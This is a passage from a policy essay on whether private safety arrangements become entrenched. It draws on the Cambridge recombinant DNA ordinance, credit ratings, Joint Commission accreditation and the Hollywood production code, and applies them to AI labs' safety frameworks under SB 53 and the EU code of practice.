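*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA research in 1977. It required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines and banned the most dangerous class of experiments. The National Library of Medicine says that none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s became law, but this ordinance did. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA. Local governments took standards that scientists had first developed for themselves and applied them to companies that the NIH could not regulate.

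At first biotechnology companies tried to avoid such rules. When Biogen looked for an American laboratory site in 1980, one of its investors warned against Cambridge. But the company wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers noticed that the political fight was already over in Cambridge, while neighbouring towns might still ban the work. The city then discovered that it had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped it write a new one.

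Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It refused a full annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site and feared that the city might change its mind. A company that has invested in complying with public rules, including good ones, can therefore come to oppose improving them as well as repealing them.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings had an official role in the United States by 1936, when the federal official who supervises national banks told them to buy only securities that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade, meaning reasonably safe. Other bank supervisors joined in two years later. Most histories nevertheless date the official role of ratings to 1975.

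In June 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended the idea to brokerage firms. It changed its rule on how much capital they had to hold, which gave them a reason to prefer bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a study of the SEC's archives, found that SEC staff had serious doubts about the ratings' reliability, especially since bond issuers were now paying for them. Some staff wanted to value the bonds at market prices instead. A letter in March 1976 made clear that the SEC meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

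Other regulators then copied the term into federal, state and foreign rules, including rules for insurers and universities. The SEC did not publish its criteria for recognising an agency until Congress ordered it to in 2006. Before the 2008 financial crisis, ten of about 150 rating agencies were recognised. White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that regulators had outsourced their judgments to the agencies, so any mistakes they made were bound to have serious consequences. The agencies gave good ratings to mortgage securities that turned out to be very risky.

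In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The SEC needed six sets of rule changes to do it. It finished five between 2011 and 2015 and the last in June 2023, according to the SEC's *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M*. By then, 48 years had passed since the SEC first referred to ratings in its rules. Part of the difficulty was that the rules still needed some measure of risk, so the SEC had to choose and defend a replacement before it could remove the ratings. In the last set of changes, it replaced one reference with an estimate of the chance of default, as described in the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*.

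The market changed little. Moody's, S&P and Fitch had issued 98.8% of all outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, according to the SEC (2025). Excluding government bonds, which the three dominate, their share in 2023 was still about 79%. Investors may trust the three most, but some have also copied the old preference into their own contracts, so a private standard can stay in use after a legislature removes it from the law. Open Banker, an opinion newsletter, reports that CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only those three agencies in several of its investment programmes.

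### The Joint Commission

The American College of Surgeons and other medical and hospital groups set up the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals in 1951 to inspect hospitals that volunteered. In July 1965 Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The government had to make sure the hospitals it paid were safe, but benefits would begin in eleven months and it had no system that could inspect thousands of hospitals in that time. So the law treated hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission as meeting almost all of Medicare's conditions.

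Congress had good practical reasons for this, much like those that supporters of the stopgap argument give today. But the 1965 law also barred the government from setting health and safety requirements for hospitals higher than the Joint Commission's. Congress fixed this worst defect seven years later, in 1972, by removing the limit and letting the government check a sample of accredited hospitals.

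The special status itself lasted much longer. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had checked between 2000 and 2002. The inspectors found that 157 failed to meet Medicare requirements, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems at 123 of those, or 78%.

Medicare officials could not respond by withdrawing the Joint Commission's status, because Congress had named the organisation in the statute. Hadfield and Freedman argue that the power to grant and withdraw a licence separates properly supervised private oversight from self-regulation, and here the government had given that power away. Congress ended the special status with a law passed in July 2008 that took effect two years later. The Joint Commission then had to apply for approval like its competitors. It was approved, and it still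 accredits most American hospitals.

The status lasted almost 45 years. It may not have made hospitals less safe, since state inspectors also miss things and a government-run system might have been worse. But officials did not have enough power to find out whether hospitals were less safe.

### Hollywood's production code

In March 1930 the big American film studios adopted a code limiting what films could show. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films were not protected speech, and several states and many cities had censorship boards. The studios wanted to prevent more of these boards, above all a federal one.

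For four years the studios often ignored their own code. In 1934, after Catholic groups threatened a boycott, the studios set up an office that had to approve each film and agreed on a $25,000 fine for releasing one without the office's seal. Because the biggest studios also owned many of the best cinemas, an independent producer without a seal had trouble finding anywhere to show a film. The federal government never created a censorship board, though the state and local boards continued.

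The code lost its justification and its means of enforcement long before it ended. An antitrust ruling in 1948 led the studios to sell their cinemas. In 1952 the Supreme Court decided that films were protected speech after all, which made censorship much harder and removed most of the threat that had justified the code. The following year United Artists released a comedy, *The Moon Is Blue*, without a seal, and it made money. The industry still kept the code, with revisions, until 1 November 1968, 38 years after adopting it, when it began rating films by the age of the audience instead.

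When the film industry replaced its production code with ratings, the government still did not take over. Two Supreme Court decisions in April 1968 had suggested that states could restrict what children saw, but the industry's ratings made such laws seem less necessary. The industry still runs the ratings, so one private system that forestalled law was replaced by another. Many people would consider that a good result, because government censorship of films would have been worse. The production code therefore shows how long a private arrangement can last, but it is weak evidence that harm follows when the state stays away.

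### Why the moratorium ended and the others lasted

| Arrangement | Began | How it changed | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium | July 1974 | Scientists lifted it in February 1975 | 7 months | Safety rules, in federal guidelines |
| Ratings in SEC rules | June 1975 | Congress ordered removal in 2010, and the SEC finished in 2023 | 48 years | The big three agencies' dominance |
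| Joint Commission's Medicare status | July 1965 | A 2008 law ended it from July 2010 | Almost 45 years | Its place as the main accreditor |
| Production code | March 1930 | The industry replaced it in November 1968 | 38 years | Industry control of film ratings |

A private arrangement is more likely to keep its defenders if it gives its members income or protection than if it only makes them give something up. The scientists who followed the moratorium wanted it to end because it stopped them from doing experiments that could make their careers, and nobody earned a living from it. The rating agencies and the Joint Commission sold services that became more valuable because the law recognised them. The production code protected large studios from censors and, for a time, from competitors.

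The scientists at Asilomar also had a government agency that could take over their rules. The NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, four months before the conference. The agency employed people who understood the science, and it could enforce its rules by withholding money from university laboratories. AI labs raise their money from investors and customers, so no American agency can enforce rules on them this way, just as the NIH could not bind Biogen.

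Legal recognition made ratings and the Joint Commission harder to dislodge, but the production code lasted for decades without it because the studios could enforce the code themselves. The labs do not control distribution the way studios controlled cinemas, though cloud computing companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft control some of it. If those companies agreed to host only models with a seal from an industry tester, their agreement would be much harder to escape than one among the labs alone.

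The scientists were also lucky to learn enough within about three years to dismiss one of their main fears. Evidence that one AI model is safe is a much weaker guide to the safety of the next, more capable one, so new evidence may not settle a dispute over AI rules in the same way.

These differences suggest that an agreed pause on AI development would probably end too soon, since every lab would lose money while it lasted. The arrangements labs set up to manage the pause, such as a shared testing body, a list of approved evaluators or a definition of a dangerous capability, pose a greater risk of entrenchment. People will have jobs running them, customers will learn to ask for approval under them, and legislators will find them convenient to cite, so an end date matters more for them than for the pause.

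A private arrangement can last a long time without being a problem. INPO, the nuclear operators' body, has operated since 1979 alongside a regulator that can close a plant, and FINRA works under an agency that can change its rules. The public needs a way to change or remove an arrangement that has stopped working, and for credit ratings and hospital accreditation, that required action by Congress.

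### Which arrangements people remember

Four cases cannot show how often private arrangements become entrenched, especially since some kinds of cases get more attention than others. Researchers write about credit ratings because of the 2008 crisis, but they are less likely to study an industry code that a routine regulation replaced after two years.

Long-lived arrangements are also easier to find because they are around for longer. Suppose that every year industries start one arrangement that lasts 2 years and one that lasts 40. Half of all arrangements are short-lived, but at any given time 2 of the short ones and 40 of the long ones exist. An observer would find that 95% were long-lived and might conclude that private arrangements almost never end.

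Other biases have the opposite effect, making private arrangements look easier to unwind. A search for cases where governments later stepped in leaves out those where they never did, and these may be the most entrenched. Asilomar may be famous partly because it ended well, since scientists have often cited it as proof that they can govern themselves.

A fairer test would list every private safety arrangement that began in a given period, including those since forgotten, and follow each one forward. Old government directories could help identify them. One from 2001, cited by Lytton, lists 180 American organisations that certified more than 850 types of product. Researchers would need to pick out the newer programmes, since the older ones had already lasted for some time.

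Even if most arrangements end on time, a minority that last for decades can make coordination a bad bargain. In the break-even example, a weaker law does damage for 60 months, and coordination is worthwhile if the chance of a weaker law is below about 18%. If the weakness instead has an even chance of lasting 2 years or 35, the time Congress took to act on credit ratings, it lasts 222 months on average, and the chance of a weaker law has to be below 5%. AI risk will not stay constant for 35 years, so the true limit is probably less strict, but the calculation shows why supporters should not be satisfied that an arrangement will usually end.

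### How company safety frameworks became law

AI companies' safety frameworks went from voluntary documents to a legal duty in just over two years. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, and California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025.

The EU's AI Act required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gave few details on how to do so. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice with those details, which independent experts had drafted with advice from companies and others. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework much like the ones the labs had invented. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it obeys the act. Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

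Supporters of the stopgap argument can argue that private practice gave lawmakers something they could enact. A year before he signed SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The frameworks provided a milder alternative that the leading labs had already shown to be workable. SB 53 also covers large developers that had made no voluntary commitments and, like the New York and Illinois acts, lets the state seek a fine when a company breaks its own framework. Illinois then required outside audits as well, so private practice did not set the upper limit on legal requirements, as it had for hospitals in 1965.

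Critics can point out that lawmakers in both California and New York had to give up bans on releasing dangerous models because of opposition from their governors.

The law has not kept the companies from weakening their promises, either. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its guarantee to pause. SB 53 allows this, as the New York and Illinois acts also will, because it requires a company to have a safety framework but lets the company decide the most important part of its contents.

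Which reading is right depends on what would have happened without the frameworks. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied to models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that voluntary frameworks made the bill unnecessary, so they probably did not cause the veto, though they probably influenced what replaced the bill. The frameworks did some good if the alternative was no law in 2025, but did harm if it was another year of argument followed by a stronger law. Two governors had refused to accept a ban, which makes no law in 2025 the more likely alternative, at least until the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 made the danger easier to see.

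The European code is another reason to doubt that private practice determines what the law can require. Under the code, companies are to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, a condition missing from the American state laws. This may be partly because European legislators had already decided that companies must reduce these risks before experts borrowed the labs' methods for doing so. In California, the labs' documents became the main duty. Even in Europe, though, each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

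There are some early signs of entrenchment. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices". This gives guidance from a body like the Frontier Model Forum a small place in the law, although developers don't have to follow it. In Europe, private standards organisations in which companies take part will draft the formal standards that eventually take over much of the code's role. But the European Commission decides whether a standard gets legal effect, so it has more control than Medicare officials had over the Joint Commission.

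As a modest safeguard, SB 53 also requires a state department to review each year, from January 2027, whether the law's main definitions, such as that of a frontier model, are out of date. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to act on them. The NIH guidelines were easier to update because the NIH could amend them itself.

States have so far strengthened their rules quickly, partly because each can go further than the last. If a federal law overrode them, only Congress could raise the standard, and Congress took 35 years to act against credit ratings and 43 to end the Joint Commission's special status. Congress could reduce the risk of such delays by letting an agency update what a framework must contain and withdraw recognition from any private tester that does poor work.
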